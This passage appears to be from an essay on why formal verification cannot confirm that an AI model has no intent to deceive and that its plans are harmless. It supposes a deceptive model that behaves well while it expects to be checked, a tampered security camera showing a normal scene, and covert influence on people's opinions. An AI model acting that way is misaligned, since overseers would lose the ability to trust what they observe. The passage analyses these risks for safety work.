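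A proof checker lets people verify a proof without understanding the concepts in it, but they still need to understand the concepts in the theorem. Mowshowitz made this point about an earlier set of results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026). Someone has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem people care about. This is usually manageable for a mathematical conjecture, because the statement is short and experts agree on what its terms mean.

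There is no comparable statement for "this model intends to deceive us" or "this plan will cause no harm". An intention is a fact about the model's internal state, and people would need a concept direction or a trustworthy description to detect it. Good behaviour doesn't rule out deception, since a deceptive model may behave well while it expects people to be checking. Researchers could show that a direction matters by suppressing it and measuring how much worse the model performs, but they still wouldn't know whether the model was using it to plan or to deceive.

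Harm is also difficult to check because a harmful plan may fail only once, and people would learn of the harm after it had happened. A chess program, by contrast, can lose thousands of games with little consequence, so its results are a safe test of its ideas. People might not recognise a plan's harm even afterwards. In the Alignment Research Center's example, the security camera shows a normal scene although someone has tampered with it. A model could similarly influence people's opinions in a way that no one has a concept for, and those people might sincerely report that they were satisfied.

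Formal checks can still cover parts of the problem. A company could require a model to prove that a program it has written never sends customer data to an outside address, and could check the proof without understanding it. But to require a proof that the program does no harm, the company would first have to define harm in a way that covers cases no one has imagined, including any that depend on concepts people lack.
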